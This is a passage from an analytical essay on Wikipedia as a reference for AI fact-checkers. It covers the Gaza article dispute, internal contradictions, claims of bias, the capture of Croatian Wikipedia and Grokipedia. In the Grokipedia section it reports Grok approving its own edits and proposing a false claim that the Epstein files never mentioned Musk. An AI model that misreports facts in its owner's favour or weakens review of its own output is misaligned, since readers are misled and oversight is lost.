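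The editors who answered him were mostly hostile. One said the existing wording had come out of dozens of hours of discussion and repeated requests for comment. Another asked why Wikipedia should give partisan commentators and governments the same weight as United Nations bodies and human rights scholars. Wales replied that neutrality required this because major governments, analysts and NGOs were still debating the question. The Signpost's draft quotes these exchanges from public posts, though Wales complained that the draft might misrepresent his views. A third editor told him to "show your homework" and that he was "just an editor". In December CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group, asked the Foundation's trustees to block what it saw as an attempt by both founders to bypass normal review.

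Both sides applied the same policy but disagreed about whose opinion counts. The editors could cite a UN commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars and numerous human rights groups, all of which have concluded that Israel committed genocide. Wales could point out that Israel denies it, that some academics and other governments reject the finding, and that South Africa's case at the International Court of Justice has so far produced only interim orders. Wikipedia prefers sources without a stake in the subject, which is a reason to discount the governments involved but not the dissenting academics. A view can also deserve most of the space in an article without being settled enough to state as fact in the first sentence.

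Wales lost the dispute, and in November 2026 the article still opened with the same definition, followed by a list of bodies that accept it and, some paragraphs later, Israel's denial and a mention of the academics who disagree. He had given up the last of his administrator powers in 2023, and the Foundation's spokesperson described him as one of hundreds of thousands of editors. This is decent evidence that a founder can't dictate an article on English Wikipedia. Editors with 500 edits and enough free time to argue for months decide what it says.

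A checker's verdict can depend on which of the two openings the article uses. With the existing first sentence, a checker would mark the atomic claim that Israel committed genocide in Gaza as supported. With Wales's wording, FActScore would mark it "not supported", and a checker with three labels would probably choose "not enough information", although nothing about the war or the scholarship had changed. A checker that reads only a few passages might also retrieve the paragraph with Israel's denial and miss the opening. None of the usual labels indicates that informed people disagree.

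The episode also gave a small example of how a claim can be verifiable but false. Several news outlets reported that Wales had locked the article, but an administrator called ScottishFinnishRadish had locked it on 28 October, five days before Wales posted anything. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) carries a correction dated 4 November. Until then, an editor could have cited a major news organisation for a false statement about Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia's public log showed who had locked the article.

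### Statements that contradict each other

Most of Wikipedia's faults are more mundane than this, and nobody is fighting over them. FActScore assumes that its reference doesn't contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their program, CLAIRE, takes one atomic claim from an article and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting information. A language model alternates between searching and evaluating the evidence for up to ten steps. It can also look up background on an unfamiliar term or check whether two people with the same name are the same person. CLAIRE then gives the claim a score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a human, who decides whether there is a real inconsistency.

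The Stanford team drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted another statement in the encyclopedia. The 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, which corresponds to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia. Semnani and colleagues describe the result as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE must have missed some contradictions. That is slightly too strong, since a true rate as low as 1.6% could have produced 3.3% in this sample by chance.

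The team assembled a larger collection of 331 contradictions. A typical one concerns the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa. The article on Oscar Niemeyer gave Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his birth year as 1902, which would make him 34. The age was probably meant for Niemeyer, who was born in December 1907, and a badly built sentence attached it to Costa. Of the 331 contradictions, 55% involved numbers, and 23% involved numbers that were off by exactly one, often a year.

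The 3.3% is the share of statements that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia, and the share that are false could be higher or lower. If five articles give the right date and a sixth gives a wrong one, all six statements count as contradicted but only one is false. An error about something no other article mentions, or one that every article repeats, isn't counted.

Contradictions within Wikipedia still cause false alarms. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and 99% of them are true. If Wikipedia contradicts itself on 3.3% of the true claims, and the checker's search finds the wrong version half the time, the checker flags about 163 true claims, compared with about 100 real errors. FActScore would differ slightly because it searches only the subject's own article, so it would give the same verdict every time, whether or not that article had the right version.

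The same problem affects the datasets used to test checkers. FEVEROUS is a large set of claims that human annotators labelled as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of its "supported" claims conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, so an annotator who had opened a different article could have labelled them refuted. A checker that found the conflicting article for half of these would be marked wrong on 3.7% of the supported claims without having made a mistake. The 7.3% rate is higher than the 3.3%, probably because a FEVEROUS claim usually combines several facts, each of which may be contradicted. For AmbigQA, a set of questions, the rate was 4.0%. The stated margin of error on the FEVEROUS figure is only half a percentage point, which implies a sample of many thousands. That many cases would take very long to confirm by hand, so the 7.3%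 may rest more on CLAIRE's judgement than the 3.3% does.

The paper also gives rates by subject, from 17.7% for history down to 5.6% for mathematics. Even the lowest is well above the overall rate of 3.3%, which an average of the subjects should match. According to the appendix, the subject rates cover "potentially inconsistent" claims, so they include flags nobody confirmed, and about half of CLAIRE's flags in the main sample failed confirmation. Two of the appendix's examples, about Ottoman naval shells and London's population, compare Wikipedia with outside historical records instead of with itself. The subject rates may rank the subjects correctly, but they don't show that a sixth of Wikipedia's statements about history contradict each other.

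The team gave eight experienced editors a browser extension that highlights CLAIRE's findings. Each editor spent 30 minutes on one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another without it, when they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight felt more confident, but they complained that it was slow and raised false alarms. The sample was tiny, and the researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so editors browsing ordinary pages would find fewer.

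Finding a contradiction is also easier than resolving it, because someone must then go back to the original sources to learn which statement is right. There is some evidence that editors do this. Semnani and colleagues looked at an older dataset built from contradictions that editors had tagged, and found that many of the contradictions were no longer on the live site. A checker that runs on an old snapshot of Wikipedia would still have them.

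CLAIRE is not ready to work without human help. On its own, it classified 69% of the test facts correctly, compared with the 59% it would have scored by answering "consistent" every time. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's models would very likely do better.

### Who is missing, and which way the text leans

The broadcaster Sandi Toksvig told a literary festival in October 2026 that only 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, and blamed the mostly male editors. *Wiki* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish political blog, quotes an Irish Times column that gives this figure. Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing biographies of women, puts the share closer to 20%.

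Neither number shows how much of the gap the editors caused. Editors may write an article about a person only if independent publications have covered them, and for most of history those publications covered women far less than men. The columnist called Wikipedia an odd target for this complaint, which is reasonable as far as blame goes. The gap still affects people who use a fact-checker built on Wikipedia, because the checker has nothing to support a true claim about a woman without an article.

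Critics on the American right make a different charge, that Wikipedia's text leans left. *Wikipedia is training Google and AI to lie to you* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the Hindu American Foundation, argues that this slant now passes into search results and AI answers. The foundation has its own dispute with Wikipedia's editors.

The usual evidence is the list of source ratings. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Sanger points out that editors restrict very few left-wing publications. These include Daily Kos, Alternet and CounterPunch, but editors restrict far more right-wing ones. Wales replies that the right has more low-quality outlets and suggests that right-wing billionaires should fund some better ones. Rhododendrites adds that editors rate a source only after people keep trying to cite it, and people try to cite unreliable right-wing sources more often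 than unreliable left-wing ones.

Counting the entries can't show which of them is right, because biased editors, worse outlets and more frequent attempts would all produce the same lopsided list. A better test would compare how editors rate left-wing and right-wing outlets with similar records of error.

Studies of the articles themselves find a modest lean to the left. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, using phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favour. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference was smaller in heavily revised articles. David Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, used a language model to rate the sentiment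 around the names of public figures. The sentiment was more negative for American politicians on the right than for those on the left. Rozado found no such pattern for British members of parliament or American think tanks, which is evidence against a uniform bias.

Neither method measures accuracy. An accurate article about a politician who went to prison will be negative. Both results are also compatible with Rhododendrites's main reply, that Wikipedia summarises universities, science and the established press, so anyone who thinks those lean left will see the same lean in Wikipedia. That is a fair defence of the editors, but it is less useful as a defence of Wikipedia as a reference, because a lean has the same effect on a checker's verdicts whether it comes from the sources or the editors.

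Rhododendrites also cites a 2019 study in which articles with many disputes over neutrality and sources tended to be of higher quality, which fits Greenstein and Zhu's finding about revisions. If this pattern holds, the greater concern is articles where one determined editor meets no opposition, and well-known, heavily disputed articles may be more reliable than they appear.

Accusations about Wikipedia's coverage of Israel come from both sides. ADL's *Damage Done*, from October 2026, criticizes the lack of any review of the work of editors whom Wikipedia banned. According to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS*, the ADL found that 91% of one such editor's changes were still in place. That figure means little without a comparable one for ordinary editors, and changes that other editors left alone may have been good. Still, the complaint identifies a real weakness, since the Arbitration Committee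 doesn't remove an editor's text when it bans them.

Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) gives its own account of twenty years of attacks by Israel and its supporters. Tech for Palestine is not a neutral observer. Jewish Insider, a news site, reported in 2024 that people in the group's online chat had coordinated 260 edits to 114 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia banned members of organised pro-Israel campaigns in 2008 and 2024. There is good evidence that both sides have tried to control articles and that Wikipedia catches some of these attempts, but it is unknown how many it misses. The safeguards need enough independent editors to work, and on the much smaller Croatian edition the administrators themselves took control.

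### AI-written text, fewer visitors and paying customers

If a language model writes part of Wikipedia, a fact-checker that relies on that part compares one model's claims with another's, while the user thinks a human source has confirmed them.

AI-written text is already entering Wikipedia. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran detection software on new English articles from August 2024 and flagged about 5% as AI-written. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so most of the flags were probably correct. The result covers only new articles, which are a small part of Wikipedia.

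Volunteers started WikiProject AI Cleanup in late 2023 to find and remove such text. They look for phrases addressed to a chatbot's user, citations to books that don't exist, and a growing list of stylistic habits. In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete unreviewed AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still accept a model's suggestions for light corrections to their own writing, provided the model adds no content, and a separate exception covers translation.

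The ban is sensible but will be hard to enforce. Editors can catch careless users by trying to look up fabricated citations. They will find it much harder to detect text from someone who asks a good model for a paragraph, attaches real sources and tidies the style, and that text may contain subtly wrong claims that the sources don't support. The rule will probably stop the worst material but miss an unknown amount of the rest.

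In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after the editors protested.

Falling traffic could do more damage in the long run. In October 2025, after improving its detection of bots disguised as people, the Foundation reported that human visits had dropped by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's own text, as well as young people's preference for social video. Wikipedia draws its new editors and donors from its readers. When fewer people read an article, fewer notice that it is out of date, so the success of AI products could gradually make the reference their checkers rely on more outdated.

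Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free, but some AI companies pay the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, Wikimedia Enterprise, for fast, reliable feeds designed for heavy users. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined. These customers pay for delivery of the text and have no say over its content. The Foundation still gets most of its income from donations, so the companies have little leverage for now. They would gain leverage if donations fell along with traffic and a few AI developers made up the difference.

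### Political attacks

Elon Musk urged people to stop donating to "Wokepedia" in December 2024. Molly White, who writes a technology newsletter, sees this as part of a wider effort by powerful figures on the American right to control information. In April 2025 the acting US attorney in Washington, Ed Martin, accused the Foundation of letting foreign actors spread propaganda and suggested that this could endanger its tax exemption. Republicans on the House oversight committee opened an investigation in August 2025. By June 2026 Sanger had become a prominent critic of the site, and editors banned him. According to the Washington Examiner piece, they banned him for promoting an "intellectual diversity" project.

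DiResta argues in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that this kind of pressure works badly on Wikipedia because "there is no editorial team to fire", and that critics have therefore turned to building rivals such as Musk's Grokipedia. This is true of Wikipedia as an institution, but it underestimates how vulnerable individual editors are. In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish newspaper, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to expose the identities of editors whose contributions it considered antisemitic. Wikipedia's editors responded by blacklisting links to the foundation's website, but that does not protect volunteers whose names and employers become public.

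A volunteer editor can avoid that risk by writing about something else. Stephen Harrison, a journalist who covers Wikipedia, wrote in February 2025 that many editors already stay away from the pages on Zionism and the Gaza war.

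## How administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia blocked editors who objected to them, and many other editors left. From about 2011 to 2020, the group controlled the encyclopedia's content and published far-right accounts of Croatian history. Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own editors and administrators, so those of the much larger English edition could not overrule the group.

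The Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021), a 61-page report by an unnamed outside expert, described the case as "project capture". Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, asked why the same thing had not happened to the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, whose readers can mostly understand one another's language. They interviewed 15 people, nine of whom had worked mainly on the Croatian or Serbian edition. Two former administrators said to have played key roles in the takeover did not reply, so the account of what happened inside the project comes largely from the group's critics.

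### From one bureaucrat to a closed system

Croatian Wikipedia started in February 2003, and its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007. A second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of them was "practically the only active bureaucrat", Wikipedia's name for a user who can appoint and remove administrators. From then on, contributors could rise only through personal ties to the core group.

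Another administrator built up a personal following, moved discussions to private Discord and Telegram channels, and appointed friends as administrators. He also installed two checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts, which helps them detect one person operating several. According to a steward, a volunteer with powers across all editions, one of these checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear him of wrongdoing.

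The group commonly rigged votes for administrator with sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that one person runs under different names. Checkusers are responsible for catching sockpuppets, so once the group controlled the checkuser posts, ordinary editors had no good way to prove that a vote was fake.

Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when administrators could block people. One editor told Kharazian and colleagues that an administrator had cited a rule against hate speech to block someone for pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another said that administrators watched for edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted them over small points of language or style. Both methods look like routine maintenance to an outsider who doesn't read Croatian.

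The Foundation's assessment concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. Cyber Security News, a trade site that summarised the assessment, adds that the group thought the edition should serve the Croatian nation-state. It also reports that people who capture a whole edition can change its content without setting off alarms. Wikipedia's defences against vandalism rely on administrators to fight it.

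### What the articles said

Jasenovac was a camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945. From 2017 to 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp, as historians do. The Croatian article also gave the much lower death tolls of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as academic estimates. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that the Ustaše murdered between 77,000 and 99,000 people there.

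In *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, the journalist Milekić (2018) connected the "labour camp" description to a wider revival of revisionist history in Croatia. This revival made the administrators' position somewhat easier to defend, because they could find published authors who agreed with them. Wikipedia's sourcing and neutrality rules are supposed to prevent this, but administrators who can block anyone also decide in practice which sources count as reliable.

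In a second example, Kharazian and colleagues cite a 2018 newspaper column in which the writer Miljenko Jergović asked how Croatian Wikipedia could contain the claim that Hitler attacked Poland in 1939 because of a genocide against Germans. There was no such genocide. Historians recognise the claim as the Nazi government's pretext for the invasion, and Hitler had ordered preparations for the invasion that April.

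Some of the damage was missing content. An editor who wrote an article about Croatia's minority languages after the group lost power said it would have been impossible before.

### Why the sister editions held out

All four editions share Wikipedia's basic principles, including neutrality, but each writes its own rules on administrators and blocks. They also differ a lot in size:

| Edition | Articles | Active editors per month | Devices used by readers |
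|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | 4 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | 2 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | 1 million |

The figures for editors and readers, from Kharazian and colleagues, are monthly averages since 2016.

The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions had the fewest editors but weren't taken over, so a shortage of editors can't be the whole explanation. Kharazian and colleagues argue that these two weren't worth taking over. Bosnian Wikipedia had few readers, and the Serbo-Croatian edition attracted people who were tired of national quarrels or had been thrown out of the other editions. A nationalist who wanted an audience would choose the Croatian or Serbian edition.

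The researchers attribute the difference between Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia to how each edition distributed power. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. This put many people with different politics in charge early on, and one editor remembered liberals and right-wingers as split about evenly. Serbian Wikipedia also had written limits on blocking and a procedure for removing administrators. Only people with enough recent edits and accounts at least three months old could vote in its elections, which made sockpuppets less useful. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still described no removal procedure in June 2021.

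Serbian Wikipedia also had an active local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, which ran outreach and education projects. The charity mostly stayed out of decisions about articles, but it brought in newcomers and made a takeover more likely to be noticed abroad.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing two editions that differed in several ways. Serbian Wikipedia had both open recruitment and formal rules, while Croatian Wikipedia had neither, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The researchers predict a medium risk for editions with only one of the two, but neither of their main cases fits that description. The departure of the Croatian founders may have mattered as much as any rule. The takeover also caused some of the gap in editor numbers, because the hostile atmosphere drove people away.

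The Serbian edition also looks less healthy than it did when the study came out. In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of its editors from all Wikimedia projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that three of them were administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats. By then, Serbian magazines had accused the edition of revisionism about the Yugoslav wars and of pro-government wording about recent anti-corruption protests.

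That doesn't establish a second capture. The Foundation gave no public reasons, and an experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection and included both supporters and opponents of the government. But good rules evidently didn't prevent trouble at the edition. In April 2026 it had just 11 active administrators for more than 713,000 articles, which makes it more vulnerable than one would expect from its rules.

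### Seven years from exposure to removal

The Daily Dot (2013), an internet news site, reported that a small cabal of right-wing administrators had gradually taken over Croatian Wikipedia. Editors raised the problem the same year on Meta, the site where volunteers discuss matters that affect more than one edition. The leading administrator kept his account until November 2020, when he was banned from all Wikimedia projects.

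Part of the delay came from the principle that each edition governs itself. This principle usually works well and protects editions from a head office with its own agenda, but it also meant that complaints from Croatian editors went first to the people they were complaining about. Editors who went to Meta found a discussion page with no reliable way to reach a decision. The Signpost (2021) reported that the assessment blamed the "evident failure" of this system and the lack of any adequate alternative. Language probably made things worse, because few of the volunteers with power over every edition could read the disputed articles.

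The Record credits the Foundation with banning the administrator, but Kharazian and colleagues mainly credit volunteers with ending the group's rule. By 2020, many of the group's members had lost their positions, and the worst offenders had been banned. The Foundation's assessment came out in June 2021, after the group's rule had ended.

The new administrators then had to write the rules that the edition had lacked. By July 2022 they had basic rules for administrators' conduct, but a policy on blocking was still a proposal that October. One of them said that fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules.

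The Foundation acted more forcefully on Chinese Wikipedia three months after the assessment. It banned seven mainland Chinese users, withdrew administrator privileges, and warned 12 users about canvassing in elections, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). That case involved threats to people as well as distorted articles. A member of one chat group had suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police.

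Faster intervention has a drawback, because the Wikimedia Foundation investigates in private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Serbian bans removed a bias or only some unpopular editors, so anyone who uses Serbian Wikipedia as a reference has to trust the Foundation's decision.

### Checking one claim against several editions

Suppose a developer in 2018 had built a checker for Croatian-language answers that used a snapshot of Croatian Wikipedia as its reference. A model writes that Jasenovac was a concentration and extermination camp run by the Ustaše. The checker splits this into three atomic claims: that it was a concentration camp, that it was an extermination camp, and that the Ustaše ran it. If the passages it retrieves call Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp" and say the Ustaše ran it, the checker finds support only for the last claim and scores the answer one out of three.

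A second model writes that Jasenovac was a collection and labour camp run by the Ustaše. This answer also contains three claims, and the checker finds support for all of them, so it gives the misleading answer full marks. If the developer used the scores as a factuality reward, the model would learn to describe the camp the way the administrators did.

Checking the same claims against other editions would have exposed the problem. The English, German, French and Spanish articles all supported the description of an extermination camp, so the Croatian article would have been the only one of the five to disagree. Editions in closely related languages are more convenient to check against, because a program can compare their wording with almost no translation. Serbian Wikipedia's editors, in particular, had little reason to play down a camp where most of the victims were Serbs.

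One disagreement between editions is weak evidence of bias, since English Wikipedia contradicts itself on about 3% of its facts. Disagreements are stronger evidence when they cluster on one subject and mostly favour one side. Suppose honest mistakes make two editions disagree on 5 of every 100 claims. If the Croatian edition differed from the others on 5 of 100 claims about chemistry but on 25 of 100 about the Ustaše, nearly always in the Ustaše's favour, chance would be a very poor explanation.

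Such a test would not have ended the administrators' control of Croatian Wikipedia any sooner, because people already knew about the problem but could not fix it. The developer of a checker, however, can stop using an edition the same day they become suspicious of it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A test of one article can miss an edition's bias. In a 2013 study that Kharazian and colleagues describe, Richard Rogers compared what different editions said about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed Bosniaks in 1995. The Croatian and Bosnian editions called the killings genocide, as two international courts have done, while an early Serbian version downplayed them. A developer who tested the Croatian edition on this article would have found nothing wrong, because Croatian nationalists had no motive to excuse a crime by Serbs.

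Rogers also found that the English article used the word "massacre", while the Dutch article used "fall of Srebrenica", where Dutch peacekeepers had been stationed. These descriptions differ in emphasis but can all be true. A program that flagged every difference in wording would raise many false alarms.

Readers also can't tell from a disagreement between editions which one is right, and a compromise can be wrong too. Croatian nationalists have long understated the number of deaths at Jasenovac, while Serbian nationalists have exaggerated it. Averaging the figures from two partisan editions would produce a number with no evidence behind it.

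Agreement between language editions is weak evidence when they share sources. Editors often translate articles from English, so five editions that agree may contain one editor's mistake copied four times. If someone took control of an English article and other editions translated it, the edition that kept the correct version would look suspect. Tracing each edition's citations would help, but it takes much more work than counting how many editions agree.

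Many subjects have no article in another language to compare. A Croatian town council or a minor local politician may appear only in Croatian Wikipedia, so a group that controlled it could write what it liked about either. Deletions are also hard to spot. The Croatian edition had 213,000 articles and the English one has about 7 million, so an article is usually missing only because nobody has written it yet.

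Editors of Azerbaijani Wikipedia made complaints similar to the Croatian ones, about abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. The case closed in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, though a steward acknowledged that the edition's problems needed more attention. A developer can easily check the genocide articles against other editions because historians and editors in many countries have written about the subject. The developer would have far fewer articles to compare on Azerbaijan's domestic politics, and some of those may be translations from the Azerbaijani edition.

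## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a company's AI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Grokipedia, and its language model Grok writes the entries and accepts or rejects corrections. The site has no elected administrators for a faction to replace. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12% of English Wikipedia's total, and had over 6 million by August 2026.

Musk wanted Grokipedia to be an alternative to Wikipedia, which he has called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the first study of the whole site, quotes his promise of "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". But much of the text came from Wikipedia. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk saying that programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify,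 and delete".

### Persuading Grok to change an entry

At launch, readers could not change anything. A few weeks later, xAI let them propose edits. TechYes' *Grokipedia update editing mess* describes the process. A reader highlights a passage, clicks "Suggest Edit" and fills in a form with a summary of the change and, optionally, new text and sources. Grok then accepts or rejects the suggestion and gives written reasons. In the first months, this typically took about three minutes.

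Grokipedia's entry on Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, described articles and disputes that never existed. Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, describes how a reader using the name Virginia Belmont asked Grok to correct the entry using Savage's blog post about it. Grok refused on the grounds that the post was self-published, possibly biased and unconfirmed by independent sources.

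Savage concedes that this is a reasonable general policy. But it makes an invented event very hard to remove, because newspapers don't report that something never happened. One claim was that a National Review writer had accused him on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement. Savage could disprove this one because the agreement did not exist until 19 August. Belmont tried again with a Justice Department press release about the plea, and Grok deleted the claim. This time it wrote that Savage's blog post was reliable because he was the subject of the article, which was much the same reason it had given before for distrusting the post.

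Grok also suggests changes to Grokipedia, which it then reviews itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of all suggestions by early 2026. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. Its review rejects some changes but is a weak check, because the same false belief may lead the model both to suggest a change and to approve it. On 31 January 2026, a day after the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

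Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes, but readers cannot see the instructions that xAI gives Grok or a full revision history like Wikipedia's. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) compared the log with the Tow Center's earlier copy and found that many edits once logged as accepted now appeared as rejected. The likely cause was a mass rewrite on 14 March, after which the software could no longer find the passages the edits referred to. On the actress Prunella Scales's page, nine of ten accepted edits were now shown as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

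Around 24 April the site stopped updating. By August, decisions were pending on 13,002 suggestions, and none of about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, sold shares to the public on 12 June, and readers suggested adding this from the next day onward. DiResta and Robertson found that SpaceX's entry still didn't mention the sale. A checker that relied on the entry would have found no support for a true claim that newspapers had widely reported.

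Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. In November, Adair found that articles were still often out of date.

xAI's control of Grokipedia doesn't break any of the site's own rules, so it would be wrong to call the site captured. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms, told CJR that it is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". It is unclear how much Musk influences particular entries, but if Grok rejects a reader's objection, the reader has nobody else to appeal to.

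### How far it departs from Wikipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8% of the launch articles and matched them by title with a Wikipedia copy from the same week. They cut the articles into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a language model to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the similarity of two passages, with vectors $u$ and $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

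$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. About 56% of the entries carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77. These scores don't measure the share of words copied, and a passage can keep a high score even if one changed word reverses its slant.

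Some entries without the notice were copies too. The entry on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station opened with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Grok made larger changes on disputed subjects. Average similarity to Wikipedia's entries was 0.73 for topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial and 0.82 for others.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the sources using the ratings that Wikipedia's editors maintain and a set of scores, from 0 to 1, that outside researchers made by combining several expert ratings of news sites.

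| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources it rates "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

According to figures from Mantzarlis that DiResta quotes, 21.7% of Grokipedia's entries on controversial topics cited a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. The gap is smaller when measured by citations, with blacklisted sources making up nearly four times as large a share in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia also cited about twice as many sources, which gave each article more chances to include a blacklisted one.

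Wikipedia has an advantage in the first three rows of the table. Its editors rated the sources and discourage one another from citing those they rated badly, so Wikipedia would score well even if the ratings were wrong. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did the study independently and released the data.

The outside scores avoid the first problem and show a smaller difference in the same direction. By those scores, very low-quality sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. Grokipedia linked 42 times to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 times to InfoWars, and Wikipedia linked to neither. Neither set of ratings covers most of either encyclopedia's citations.

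Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, sorted citations by type instead of judging their reliability. They collected the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of 1,000 heavily revised articles in September 2026 and had a language model put nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of citations to think tanks and campaign groups was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share to user-generated content, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

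The academic figures seem to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The studies used different samples, but their different counting methods probably explain more of the discrepancy. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the newer study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Many of these are academic books, which a count of websites misses, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the books themselves. Their classifier makes mistakes, and a second model disagreed with it on 18% of a test sample, but such errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

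The evidence on political slant is more mixed. Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise a study by Mohammadi and Yasseri in which entries Grok had substantially rewritten cited news outlets further to the right on subjects such as religion and history. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also describe a study in which language models rated Grokipedia's biographies of politicians as more ideologically biased than Wikipedia's. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) mapped who does what to whom in articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias told largely the same stories, but on some topics Grokipedia's opening sections contained more praise or more language of conflict.

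Small differences in framing can still change a verdict. Grokipedia's article on media bias in the United States defined the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the major news outlets. Wikipedia's article gave a history of partisan newspapers and professional journalism. A checker would find support for the claim that these outlets lean left in Grokipedia's article, but perhaps not in Wikipedia's.

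### Errors in individual entries

None of these comparisons tested whether the entries were true. The best evidence of their accuracy comes from people who know a subject well, often because the entry is about them. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in the 5,600-word Grokipedia entry about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He found none in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him. An article of that length would have had four errors at Grokipedia's rate. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name.

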